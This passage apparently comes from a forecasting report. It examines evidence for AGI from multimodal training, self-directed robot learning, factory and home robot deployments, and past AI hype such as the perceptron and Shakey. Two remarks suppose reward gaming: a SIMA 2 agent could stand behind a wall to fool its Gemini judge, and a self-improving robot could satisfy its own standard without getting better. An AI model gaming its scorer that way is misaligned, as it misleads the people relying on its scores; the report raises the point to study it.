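Touch has a more obvious use in robotics than in language. When a robot hand closes around a plug, the fingers often hide it from the camera, and the image doesn't show how hard they are squeezing. Pressure sensors can supply this missing information. A laboratory could measure the benefit by training the same hand on the same demonstrations, with and without the sensor readings, and comparing how often it inserts the plug.

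Even a large improvement on that test would only be in handling objects, so it would bear directly only on definitions of AGI that include manual work. To learn whether touch also improves thinking, researchers could first test whether data from robot fingers brings a model's ratings of words like "rough" and "slippery" closer to human ones, since text-trained models are known to be weak at this. If it didn't, there would be little reason to expect the data to help with law or mathematics.

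### Might the benefit appear only at scale?

The controlled comparisons used small models and little text, so defenders of multimodal training can argue that the benefit appears only in larger systems. Many abilities of language models were weak or absent at small sizes. Learning vision may also take up capacity that a small network needs for language but a large one could spare.

There is some evidence for this. FLAVA's developers reported that the full model did better on language-only tasks than a text-only version. Amariucai and Warstadt made the same comparison with less data and found no reliable gain. They call the FLAVA result anecdotal, but it is what we would expect if the reply is correct.

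The results on children's videos also suggest that a model with poor vision may be unable to learn much about language from pictures, because word learning improved so much when the vision model was trained on 1.7 billion images. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, however, because Takmaz and colleagues used a large, already trained model for vision and their system still did slightly worse on grammar.

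Hu and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite pattern. In a 2024 study by Chengxu Zhuang and others, images helped models learn from small amounts of text, but the advantage could disappear with more training. That would make sense if text eventually supplies the same information. A photograph of a kitchen adds less for someone who has already read many descriptions of kitchens.

Small experiments are bad at distinguishing these possibilities. Suppose the score of a model varies by about 1 point (one standard deviation) when researchers repeat its training. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% threshold, they need roughly this many runs of each model:

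runs needed ≈ 16 × (variation between runs / true gain)²

Detecting a gain of 1 point would take about 16 runs with images and 16 without, and detecting 0.2 points would take about 400 of each. A gain that small could still matter if it grew with scale. For example, a gain of 0.2 points at 100 million words that doubled with every tenfold increase in text would reach 6.4 points at 10 trillion words. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a null result at child scale is compatible with a substantial benefit in the largest models.

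Researchers could settle the question by running the fair test at several model sizes and checking whether the gain grows. At each size, they would train one model on captions with their pictures and another on the same captions alone. They could train a third with the same pictures attached to the wrong captions. If the third model did as well as the first, the improvement couldn't come from the link between words and the world. They would test all the models using only text, including some about subjects that nobody can photograph.

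If the gain rose steadily over, say, a thousandfold increase in text and computation, forecasters who have dismissed multimodal training should change their minds, even if the gain in the smallest models was zero. They would then have a reason to take new robot data seriously under a mental definition of AGI, unless ordinary video produced the same gain. If the gain stayed near zero across that range, anyone who still claimed that it would appear at the next size up would need to explain why it hadn't begun to show.

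## Experiments on self-directed learning

People chose nearly all the data in the experiments described so far, by steering robots, writing captions or putting a camera on a child's head. A system that gathered its own experience might keep learning without them, which is why companies link robots that "teach themselves" to AGI. The phrase covers four abilities, and a system can have one without the others:

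- It practises a task that people have set, and improves.
- It judges for itself whether an attempt succeeded.
- It chooses what to try next.
- It adds new skills without losing old ones.

A factory robot that adjusts its grip until a sensor detects a firm hold already tries actions and checks their results, in a small way. Choosing goals and retaining skills are much harder.

### Rewarding curiosity

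A robot without a task has no reason to prefer one movement to another. One solution, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored in the early 1990s, is to reward it for being surprised. The robot predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

curiosity reward = ‖actual next observation − predicted next observation‖²

The robot gets a large reward at first for moving an unfamiliar drawer. Once it can predict how the drawer slides, that reward disappears, and the robot can get more by trying something else.

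A robot rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck on random events. Suppose it can open a drawer or roll a die. The best prediction for the die is 3.5, and the average squared error of that prediction is about 2.9, no matter how often the robot rolls. The reward for opening the drawer falls to zero as the robot learns to predict the result, but the die keeps producing errors, so the robot ends up rolling it forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a screen full of static has the same effect.

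A common remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the *fall* in prediction error. The robot then gets no reward from the die, because its prediction error has stopped falling. But it could still be rewarded for getting steadily better at predicting how socks land on the floor. Curiosity gives a system something to learn, though not necessarily something useful. The recent systems described here instead get their goals from people or from models trained on human writing.

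### Practice on tasks that people set

In *RoboCat* (2023), Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues trained a Google DeepMind network to control several kinds of robot arm, then used it to produce some of its own training data. For each new task, people first steered a robot through 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. The team fine-tuned a copy of the network on these, let it practise the task, and added recordings of that practice to the training data for the next version.

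To measure the benefit of the self-generated recordings, Bousmalis and colleagues trained two smaller networks on the same demonstrations of four tasks and gave one of them the recordings as well. That network did better on all four tasks. It also had more data, so the test doesn't show whether a robot's own recordings are as good as extra human ones, though they are certainly cheaper. The team completed only one round, so it's unknown whether a second would have added anything. They also point out that the process isn't autonomous, since people start and stop the data collection and the network doesn't learn while the robot is working.

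Physical Intelligence went further in 2025 with π∗0.6, which learns from its failures too. As Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, the robot attempts a task and a person marks the attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain before success, and treats failure as a very large number of steps. The system can then score each stretch of movement:

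advantage = steps remaining before − steps remaining after − steps taken

If the network predicts 100 more steps, the robot moves for 10, and the network then predicts only 70, the advantage is 100 − 70 − 10 = 20, meaning the robot reached that point 20 steps sooner than predicted. The developers label each movement's advantage as good or bad, train on all the movements, and ask for good ones when the robot is working, much as they later did with the quality labels in π0.7.

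The robots tried to fold T-shirts and shorts 300 times in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and the number of successful folds per hour rose by about 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts per round and another 360 in which an operator could step in. Output fell after the first round, then rose to about twice its original level. For making espresso and folding more varied laundry, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

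These are large gains for anyone who wants robots to do paid work. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. They are weaker evidence of general ability, because practice made the robots better at tasks that people had chosen and already demonstrated. Amin and colleagues write that the system is "not fully autonomous", since people score the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. The robot finds new solutions mainly through human corrections and random variation in its movements.

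Secondhand descriptions of an experiment can leave out the human help. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, says that in the same method a vision-language model scores the attempts and the failures are thrown away. In the original paper, people score the attempts and the failures stay in the training data. Someone who read only the review would think the robot could judge its own work.

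### Systems that choose and score their own tasks

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 gets both its tasks and its scores from AI models. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is a version of Gemini that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing. The team then put it in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its training. One Gemini model suggested tasks that looked achievable, and another watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success.

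The team first tested the scoring alone, on a fixed set of tasks. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. However, the same Gemini model scored both the practice and the test. If that model scores a campfire hidden behind a wall as one that has been put out, the agent can raise its score by standing behind the wall.

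A second test gives better evidence, because the rules of the game determined how far the agent got, rather than Gemini's scoring. The agent practised tasks that Gemini chose, and people then instructed it to advance through the game. It got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. In a third test, the agent practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds, and its scores then rose on most tasks in natural scenes. This is some evidence of transfer, though the tasks mostly involved finding things and Gemini again did the scoring.

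The approach may work because judging whether a task was done well is easier than doing it. Without game training, Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of the tasks in the games used to train SIMA 2, yet Gemini models could recognise success well enough to teach the agent. But relying on Gemini's scores also limits what the agent can learn, because they would be useless in a domain so new that Gemini can't tell good work from bad. The agent is also only partly independent of human data, because Gemini learned what is worth doing in a game from things people wrote and recorded.

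Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, built a similar loop, called FIND, for a real robot. They wrote a list of eight tasks, such as putting a cube into a bowl. A vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible, and the system favours those it has recently failed at:

chance of practising a task = (1 − its recent success rate) / (sum of the same quantity over all possible tasks)

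A task with a 20% success rate gets four times as much practice as one with an 80% success rate. Each task also has a small minimum weight, so the robot never drops it completely. After each attempt, the model compares pictures of the table from before and after to decide whether the attempt succeeded. The robot rarely needs a person to reset the scene, because when a cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out.

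Average success across the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. People assessed these final results, which avoids the main problem with SIMA 2's scores. In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes.

FIND's rule has a weakness similar to that of curiosity rewards. A robot will keep giving an impossible task the highest priority because it never succeeds at it. If seven tasks had success rates of 80% and an eighth was impossible, the robot would spend about 42% of its practice on the eighth whenever all of them were available. Fang and colleagues avoid this by listing only tasks that the robot can already do some of the time. This is sensible, but the robot then refines skills it already has instead of discovering new ones.

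The table lists what people contributed to each system.

| System | Choice of tasks | Scores during practice | Resets | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCat | People | Network trained on human labels | Mostly automatic, using tasks that undo each other | 100 to 1,000 demonstrations per new task |
| π∗0.6 | People | People | People | Demonstrations, plus corrections on some tasks |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini, following people's prompts | Gemini, with a rubric matched to human preferences | Nothing physical to reset | Recordings of people playing other games |
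| FIND | The system, from a list people wrote | Vision-language model | Mostly avoided, with 30 interventions in six hours | Demonstrations of the tasks |

π∗0.6 had the most human help of the four systems and did the hardest physical work. A robot that made espresso as reliably as π∗0.6, but chose and scored its own practice, would be a bigger advance than any of these four.

### Keeping old skills

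Retention is similar to long-term memory storage, an ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at zero, so progress on retention could matter outside robotics. But these experiments mostly work around forgetting.

RoboCat's fine-tuned copies could get worse at their original tasks, so the team retrained the whole network on the old and new recordings together. This generally worked, and the full network did better on a set of building tasks than a network trained only on those tasks. But combining the recordings could also weaken a skill. A specialist copy of an earlier network stacked a blue object on a green one in 88% of trials, while the final network did so in 45%.

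Amin and colleagues start each round from the original pretrained model because they found this helps avoid drift. FIND leaves π0.5 frozen and trains a small network to correct its movements, so π0.5 itself doesn't forget anything or learn anything new.

SIMA 2 lost some of its underlying model's abilities. After game training, it scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The developers had mixed ordinary Gemini data into the training to preserve these abilities, and they call the reductions modest. But these are the abilities that count under a mental definition of AGI, and a drop of almost a fifth in the science score is a real loss.

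Retraining is a reasonable way for a machine to keep its skills when there are few rounds of learning, but the amount of processing grows quickly with more rounds. If every round adds the same amount of data and the developers retrain on everything each time, 100 rounds require processing 5,050 rounds' worth of data, compared with 100 for a system that could learn from only the new data. Cheaper computation would reduce this disadvantage, so it doesn't prove that retraining can't lead to general intelligence.

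### Integral AI's "AGI-capable" model

In December 2025, Integral AI announced that it had successfully tested "the world's first AGI-capable model". The company set three criteria for AGI:

- Autonomous skill learning means that the system teaches itself entirely new skills in novel domains, without existing datasets or human intervention.
- Safe and reliable mastery means that it learns without catastrophic risks or unintended side effects.
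- Energy efficiency means that learning a skill takes no more energy in total than a human would need to learn it.

The company also reported that robots had learned new skills in real-world environments "without human supervision". If the robots had no demonstrations, scores, resets or task list from people, they did something that none of the four systems above has done. But the press release doesn't name the skills or give the number of trials, the success rates or the energy used. It mentions an interactive sandbox, which might be a useful test if outsiders could choose the tasks.

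Later coverage adds claims but no measurements. Danaylov (2025) calls the claim credible in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, a write-up of his interview with Tarifi, the company's chief executive. Tarifi told him that the system generates its own training data, "dreams" to consolidate its memories and keeps updating itself without catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills during new training. That would be the retention the other experiments lack, but Danaylov cites no paper, data or outside test, even in the version revised in July 2026. The Blaze mostly repeats the release, though it notes that the risks in the second criterion are unclear. Without results to examine, a forecaster can give the announcement only the small weight given to a company's unconfirmed word in the earlier example.

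Even if results showed that a system met the criteria, it might not have general intelligence. A simple program can learn noughts and crosses by playing against itself. It needs no dataset or help, poses no danger, and may well use less energy than a child learning the game. Only the words "entirely new skills in novel domains" exclude it, so the claim depends on which domains the system can learn and how well, and the criteria set no minimum for either. Most definitions of AGI would cover a system that could teach itself any human skill to a professional standard, but not one that had only taught itself to open five kinds of jar.

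A system could also be AGI without meeting the criteria. Software that outperformed professionals at every desk job would qualify under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition even if it had learned from enormous datasets. People would also have trouble meeting the criteria, since surgeons learn from teachers and books, and children break things.

The energy criterion is demanding, but it tests energy efficiency more than generality. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so ten hours of practice use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours. One 700-watt AI chip uses that much in 17 minutes. Counting the energy used to pretrain the model would make the criterion much harder to meet, although one could then argue for also counting the energy a person used in childhood.

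### Evidence that would change a forecast

As with tests of generalisation, outsiders should choose the novel domains after training ends. Learning to repair a bicycle and to tie unfamiliar knots would be a better test than learning to move eight objects around a table. If AGI is defined by mental abilities, the test should include something like working out how to use unfamiliar software by trying it.

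The developers should also publish a full account of human help, including demonstrations, scores, resets, corrections, the list of tasks, the prompts and the data behind any model used as a judge. FIND's count of 30 interventions in six hours is a good start. It would also help to have a control robot practise randomly chosen tasks for the same number of hours. If it improved as much as the robot being tested, that robot's ability to choose its own tasks would have contributed nothing.

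Success on a fixed set of tasks has to level off as it nears 100%, even if the robot is still learning, so the time each new skill takes is a more informative measure. A robot that needed ten hours for its first skill and one hour for its twentieth would have become better at learning, whereas one that needed ten hours every time would have acquired twenty skills without getting better at learning.

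In their survey *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test for what they call physical recursive self-improvement, in which a robot also improves the procedure by which it learns. Researchers would use the old and new procedures to train the same robot, with the same experience and budget, and compare the results across several tasks. The system must have no control over the tasks or the scoring, because if it judged its own changes, it could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the work they surveyed, up to October 2026, shows substantial progress in self-improvement but doesn't yet demonstrate the recursive kind.

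Such a result would be surprising, and it should change many forecasts if another laboratory repeated it on different robots. Forecasters with a mental definition of AGI should still ask whether the new procedure also speeds up learning outside robotics. They should also ask for repeated tests of the old skills, since a system that learns its twentieth skill quickly by overwriting its third hasn't gained much. If robots with far more practice keep levelling off after a few rounds, people who expect AGI to come from machines that teach themselves should move their dates later.

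## Robots outside the laboratory

A demonstration shows that a robot can do something at least once. Putting the robot to work for a customer can show how many hours it runs, how often a person has to step in, how many different jobs it can do, whether it recovers from its own mistakes, and what the work costs.

AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoids, combined some of these into one measure in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* gives the definition:

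effective work hours = active robots × autonomous hours per robot × output efficiency

Output efficiency compares completed work with a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that each work alone for eight hours at 40% of the benchmark would score 32 hours. This measure is much more useful than a count of robots shipped, but it leaves out cost and variety. A fleet that only moves boxes could score as high as one that does hundreds of jobs.

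### Why small failure rates matter

Most useful jobs take several steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. If a robot succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through ten of them is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So a robot that looks competent at every step fails the whole job about two times in three. In the last column of the table, the robot detects each failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success.

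| Success at each step | All 10 steps | All 100 steps | All 100 steps, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 78% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 99.99% |

A robot that succeeds on 90% of its attempts can reach 99% with a single retry. But it has to notice that it failed, and the damage has to be reversible. It can pick up a dropped towel and try again, but not a shattered wine glass.

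Real failures often come in clusters. A robot that does everything right in nine homes out of ten and nothing right in the tenth averages 90% success per step and still finishes a ten-step job 90% of the time. Retrying wouldn't help it in the tenth home. To tell this robot from one whose failures are spread evenly across homes, we need records from many places, which demonstrations rarely provide.

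### Factories and warehouses

In 2025, Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet metal for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded over 90,000 parts. Figure wanted each cycle to take 84 seconds, the robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and nobody to have to pause or reset it during a shift. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets.

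The published totals imply an average of roughly 150 seconds per cycle, since 90,000 parts at three per cycle make 30,000 cycles. That is far slower than the target, but the robots may have spent much of the time waiting for the next car. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that carmakers publish almost no direct comparisons of humanoids' speed with people's.

The accuracy target is also less strict than it sounds. At 150 seconds per cycle, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles. A robot that got 99% of them right would finish only 9% of its shifts without an error. For a 90% chance of an error-free shift, it could fail only about once in 2,300 cycles. A robot could therefore meet the accuracy target and still need a person's help on most days, unless it fixed its own mistakes.

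BMW brought Figure back for a second job, which is better evidence that the first pilot was useful than Figure's own praise. BMW Group calls that pilot successful. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the new job, in which a newer robot picks out parts that arrive in varying positions and pulls a heavy cart. This is harder than loading sheet metal, but the announcement gives no success rate, running time or count of interventions.

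About a dozen Kuavo humanoids, made by Leju Robotics, handle parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes about 15, so the robot loads roughly 40% as many parts per hour.

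A thousand hours is not much for a dozen robots. If that is their combined total, each robot ran for about 83 hours, or two working weeks in a year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled only about five parts an hour.

In a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 98% would greatly reduce the human help it needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a person takes two minutes to fix each failure. At 60 attempts an hour, a 90% success rate would require 12 minutes of that person's time per robot, so one person could look after at most five robots, compared with 25 at a 98% success rate.

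Humanoid plans to put 1,000 to 2,000 robots in the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032. The first rollout is due to start in December 2026 (TimesLIVE, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*, 2026), so the plan is evidence of a customer's interest but not yet of how well the robots perform.

A live broadcast is harder to polish than a clip. On 13 May 2026, Figure streamed its robots sorting small packages for eight hours. Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026) reports the chief executive's claim that they worked autonomously and at human speed, about three seconds per package. The stream is good evidence of endurance at one job. It is weaker evidence of how long a single robot can run, because several shared the work. Turning barcodes face down for eight hours also does very little to test whether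 the robots can handle varied work.

### What the work costs

The best public accounts come from Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries totes (plastic storage boxes) in warehouses. Agility Robotics (2026) reports that since June 2024 Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a site in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. That is about 165 per weekday. Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* reports that the company doesn't disclose how many robots it has deployed, so this rate is hard to judge.

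Agility had about $1.8 million of revenue in 2025 and lost $138.1 million, according to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. More than half of the revenue reportedly came from five robots that one of Agility's investors bought. A Russian report, *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), puts the loss on sales at $2.7 million, before research and other costs. On these figures, Agility's direct costs were about $2.50 for each dollar of revenue.

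Young companies often lose money, and Agility has more than $300 million in orders for its next model, Digit 5. Those orders depend on Agility delivering the robots on time with the promised features, so they are evidence that a customer wants such a robot at that price, but not that the robot exists.

### Homes and remote operators

Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different and people keep moving things. 1X sells NEO for $20,000 as a robot for chores such as laundry and dishes. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and probably can't handle anything longer than 30 seconds. For other chores, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely.

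SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test of the robot NEO in which a person steered every movement. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold a piece of clothing. Since a human was making all the decisions, the slowness must have come from the robot's body or the remote controls. Better software might make the remote controls unnecessary, but the robot would still have the same body.

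1X is open about the operators and uses their sessions to train the robot. Tesla was less open in October 2024, when its Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. People remotely controlled some of what the robots did, and SMARTmania reports that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, didn't mention it on stage. A guest who thought the robots were acting alone would have credited them with the operators' intelligence.

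The most useful number for a forecaster would be the share of working time during which a person controls the robot. If robots need an operator 10% of the time, a fleet needs at least one operator for every ten robots, while at 1% one operator might cover a hundred. The accounts of NEO describe which tasks the robot needs help with but don't give this share.

Spirit AI, a Chinese company that develops software for robots, has reached a 90% success rate on simple tasks in "structured living-room environments", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Chinese ‘robot brain’ startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). A household that asked for ten such tasks a day would see about one failure a day, and probably more in a cluttered room. Spirit AI's deployments are still in industry and retail, with tens of robots on production lines at the battery maker CATL and the retailer JD.com,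 which is also one of its investors.

### The embroidery video

In late December 2025, the Chinese start-up TARS Robotics demonstrated a humanoid robot that the company said threaded a needle and embroidered a design on fabric. Doing this reliably would be impressive, because thread is soft, the eye of a needle is tiny and the job takes two hands.

The public evidence was a single edited clip. SlashGear's *Chinese Company Claims This AI Robot Just Achieved A World's-First Dexterity Feat* reports that the clip includes computer animation and shows no technicians or reporters, and that there is no complete recording of the demonstration. Viewers can't tell how many attempts came first or whether a person was steering the arms. A robot that threads a needle one time in ten has an 88% chance of doing it at least once in 20 attempts, so even a genuine clip could still come from a very unreliable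 robot.

The robot may well have done what TARS said. The company could remove most of the doubt by letting a visitor choose the pattern and filming the whole job without cuts, including any failures.

### Brooks's case against today's humanoids

Rodney Brooks thinks humanoids won't learn skills like threading a needle from their current training. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts with the successes of machine learning with speech, images and text. In each case, he argues, engineers first put the raw data into a form suited to human perception or language. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands, a technique with roots in telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch.

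He then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In two videos from a Swedish laboratory, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it, first in seven seconds and then, with her fingertips numbed, in about four times as long. Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots on videos of people's hands, but videos don't record what the hands feel. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

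The match videos are weaker evidence than they seem. The woman did light the match. She had also learned to do it with feeling in her fingers, whereas a robot can practise without touch from the start. One reader of the essay mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing demands. He added that nobody without touch could recognise the objects in a bag and pull out the right one without looking.

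Brooks admits that language models surprised him by getting so far without any experience of the world, so he might be underestimating video in the same way. But a language model is trained on examples of the text it has to produce, while a robot hand has to produce forces, which video doesn't show directly.

Companies can also give robots a sense of touch. NEO's new hands have touch sensors and force control, but Vargas (2026) reports in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy. If robots with touch succeeded where robots with only cameras failed, Brooks would be right that touch matters, though his predicted date might be wrong.

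Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, makes a different objection in a profile of Brooks published by Deccan Herald. He argues that general-purpose robots can be valuable without human-level dexterity. That is plausible for carrying totes, but it gives up the claim that a humanoid can step into any manual job, which is the claim Brooks is attacking. (Both men have a commercial interest. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.)

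### Forecasts of a "ChatGPT moment"

Robotics companies use the term "ChatGPT moment" for a software advance that would make robots useful to a much wider range of customers. Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of Spirit AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that he expects a "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027. People will then be able to speak to a robot, he said, and it will carry out reasonable actions "to attempt the task".

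This is more modest than it sounds, because an attempt can fail. GPT-3 also came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Gao expects that in about two years robots will do simpler tasks in commercial services, and says entering homes is far harder.

Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October 2026 that a robotics breakthrough could come within one or two years. According to TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027*, he thinks a GPT-7 model from OpenAI might solve the problem directly. That would be another case of general AI improving robots. Forecasters would already have seen most of what GPT-7 could do, so its success in controlling a robot should change their forecasts only to the extent that they had doubted it could do so.

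Brooks and Gao disagree less than their headlines suggest, because a robot could understand almost any spoken request in 2027 and still be unable to button a shirt. They disagree mainly about industry. Gao sees the next one to two years as the first opportunity for industrial applications, while Brooks expects no profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity before about 2035.

### What would settle the disagreement

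The word "humanoid" could make the disagreement impossible to settle. Brooks predicts that people will use it for robots with wheels and simple grippers, and robots from the companies Spirit AI and Humanoid already have wheels. If one of these robots made money moving boxes in 2028, both sides could say they had been right.

A fair test requires choosing the work and the standard in advance. For example, a customer with no stake in the manufacturer could use 100 humanoids for a year on work that needs fingers, such as fitting cables. An outside auditor would publish the interventions per hour, the share of time under remote control and the full cost per finished unit, including repairs and operators. If the robots were cheaper than people before 2030, Brooks would be wrong. If no such result had appeared by then, that would be strong evidence against forecasts of early industrial success,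 though it would not settle Brooks's longer forecast.

Gao's milestone concerns understanding, so outsiders should test for it with unfamiliar tasks and count sensible attempts as well as completed ones. If robots often made sensible attempts but dropped many objects, the results would support both Gao and Brooks.

### Why profit is different from general intelligence

A robot can make money without being general. Fixed robot arms have done so for decades, and Kuavo could become profitable at ZhaoFeng just by loading the same bearings faster. Batteries also affect how much a robot can earn. According to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, the current Digit runs for two minutes per minute of charging, and Digit 5 will run for ten. This would raise the longest possible working day from 16 hours to almost 22 without making the robot more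 intelligent.

Poor sales can likewise come from weak hardware. The forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW. Factories would return a robot whose wrist broke every week, even if the robot understood every instruction.

As with robots that teach themselves, the effort a robot needs to learn each additional job is better evidence of generality than sales are. Kuavo needed about 15,000 practice grasps before it could hold ZhaoFeng's parts steadily. If it could learn later jobs from a spoken explanation alone, that would be a reason to expect capable physical AI sooner, even if the robot were still too expensive to sell.

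Deployment figures are most directly relevant if AGI means replacing nearly all human labour at lower cost, because reliability and price are then part of the definition. They barely matter for the Metaculus question with the model car, because a single successful assembly could satisfy it.

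## Past claims that a machine was a step to general intelligence

Researchers and journalists have announced steps towards general intelligence since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to see what became of many of them. The perceptron, Shakey, Cog and OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand all did something new. None led to general intelligence as soon as their admirers hoped, but some mattered more in the long run than critics expected.

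### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that simulated a perceptron, an early neural network. The program ran on an IBM computer and learned in about fifty tries to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. Rosenblatt also built the perceptron as a machine, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors.

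The simplest perceptron for this task has two inputs. One, x₁, is 1 if there is a mark on the left, and the other, x₂, is 1 if there is a mark on the right. The perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and compares the total with a threshold *t*:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > *t*, otherwise 0

In the textbook version, a wrong answer shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have given the correct answer. People were impressed that nobody had to write a rule for left and right.

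*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a New York Times report that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt (1958) shared this enthusiasm. He wrote in his laboratory's magazine that summer that a machine would soon be able to recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control".

The perceptron turned out to have severe limits. The simple version above can't pick out the cards with a mark on exactly one side. To accept a card with either mark alone, it needs w₁ > *t* and w₂ > *t*. To reject a blank card, it needs *t* ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so it also accepts a card with both marks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about such limits, and funding for AI research in general fell sharply in the 1970s.

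Networks with more layers can solve the card problem, but a good way to train them only became widely known in the 1980s. Mitchell calls the perceptron a rudimentary precursor of today's deep neural networks. So Rosenblatt was working on something important, but a forecaster who moved their AGI forecast to the 1960s because of it would have been badly wrong.

### Shakey and the article in Life

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute with a television camera, a range finder and a computer in another room. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) described watching it receive an order to push a block off a platform that its wheels couldn't climb. It pushed a ramp against the platform, detected that only one corner was touching, straightened the ramp, rolled up and pushed the block off.

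Nilsson (2010), who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of AI, explains that a colleague designed the task to test indirect reasoning. But the surroundings made it much easier. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe half a dozen rooms of large blocks, which the team had painted so that the edges would show up on a poor camera. According to a project report that Nilsson quotes, Shakey's world also stood still unless the robot moved, and the robot couldn't start a second problem until it had finished the first.

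Darrach described Shakey rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, a speed at which it would cover a kilometre in about nine minutes. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer, remembers the robot as slow and laborious, and doubts that it travelled a kilometre in all the time it was in use.

The article's claims went far beyond the ramp task. Darrach called Shakey a person and wrote that, with very little change, it could work in warehouses, libraries and assembly lines. He also quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Darrach checked this prediction with other researchers. Many thought it a little wishful, and a common reply was "give us 15 years".

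Histories of AI by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier record that Minsky later insisted Life had misquoted him. His claim is believable because the article is careless, misspelling the robot's name and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Three years before the article, Minsky had also published a much longer timeline, predicting that the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

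Quotations in this area also seem to change as people repeat them. In Life, Minsky says that if we're lucky, computers might keep us as pets. American Heritage (2001) reports that he said in the 1960s that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep us as pets. None of this proves that Darrach misreported the forecast, and there is no obvious way to settle the question now.

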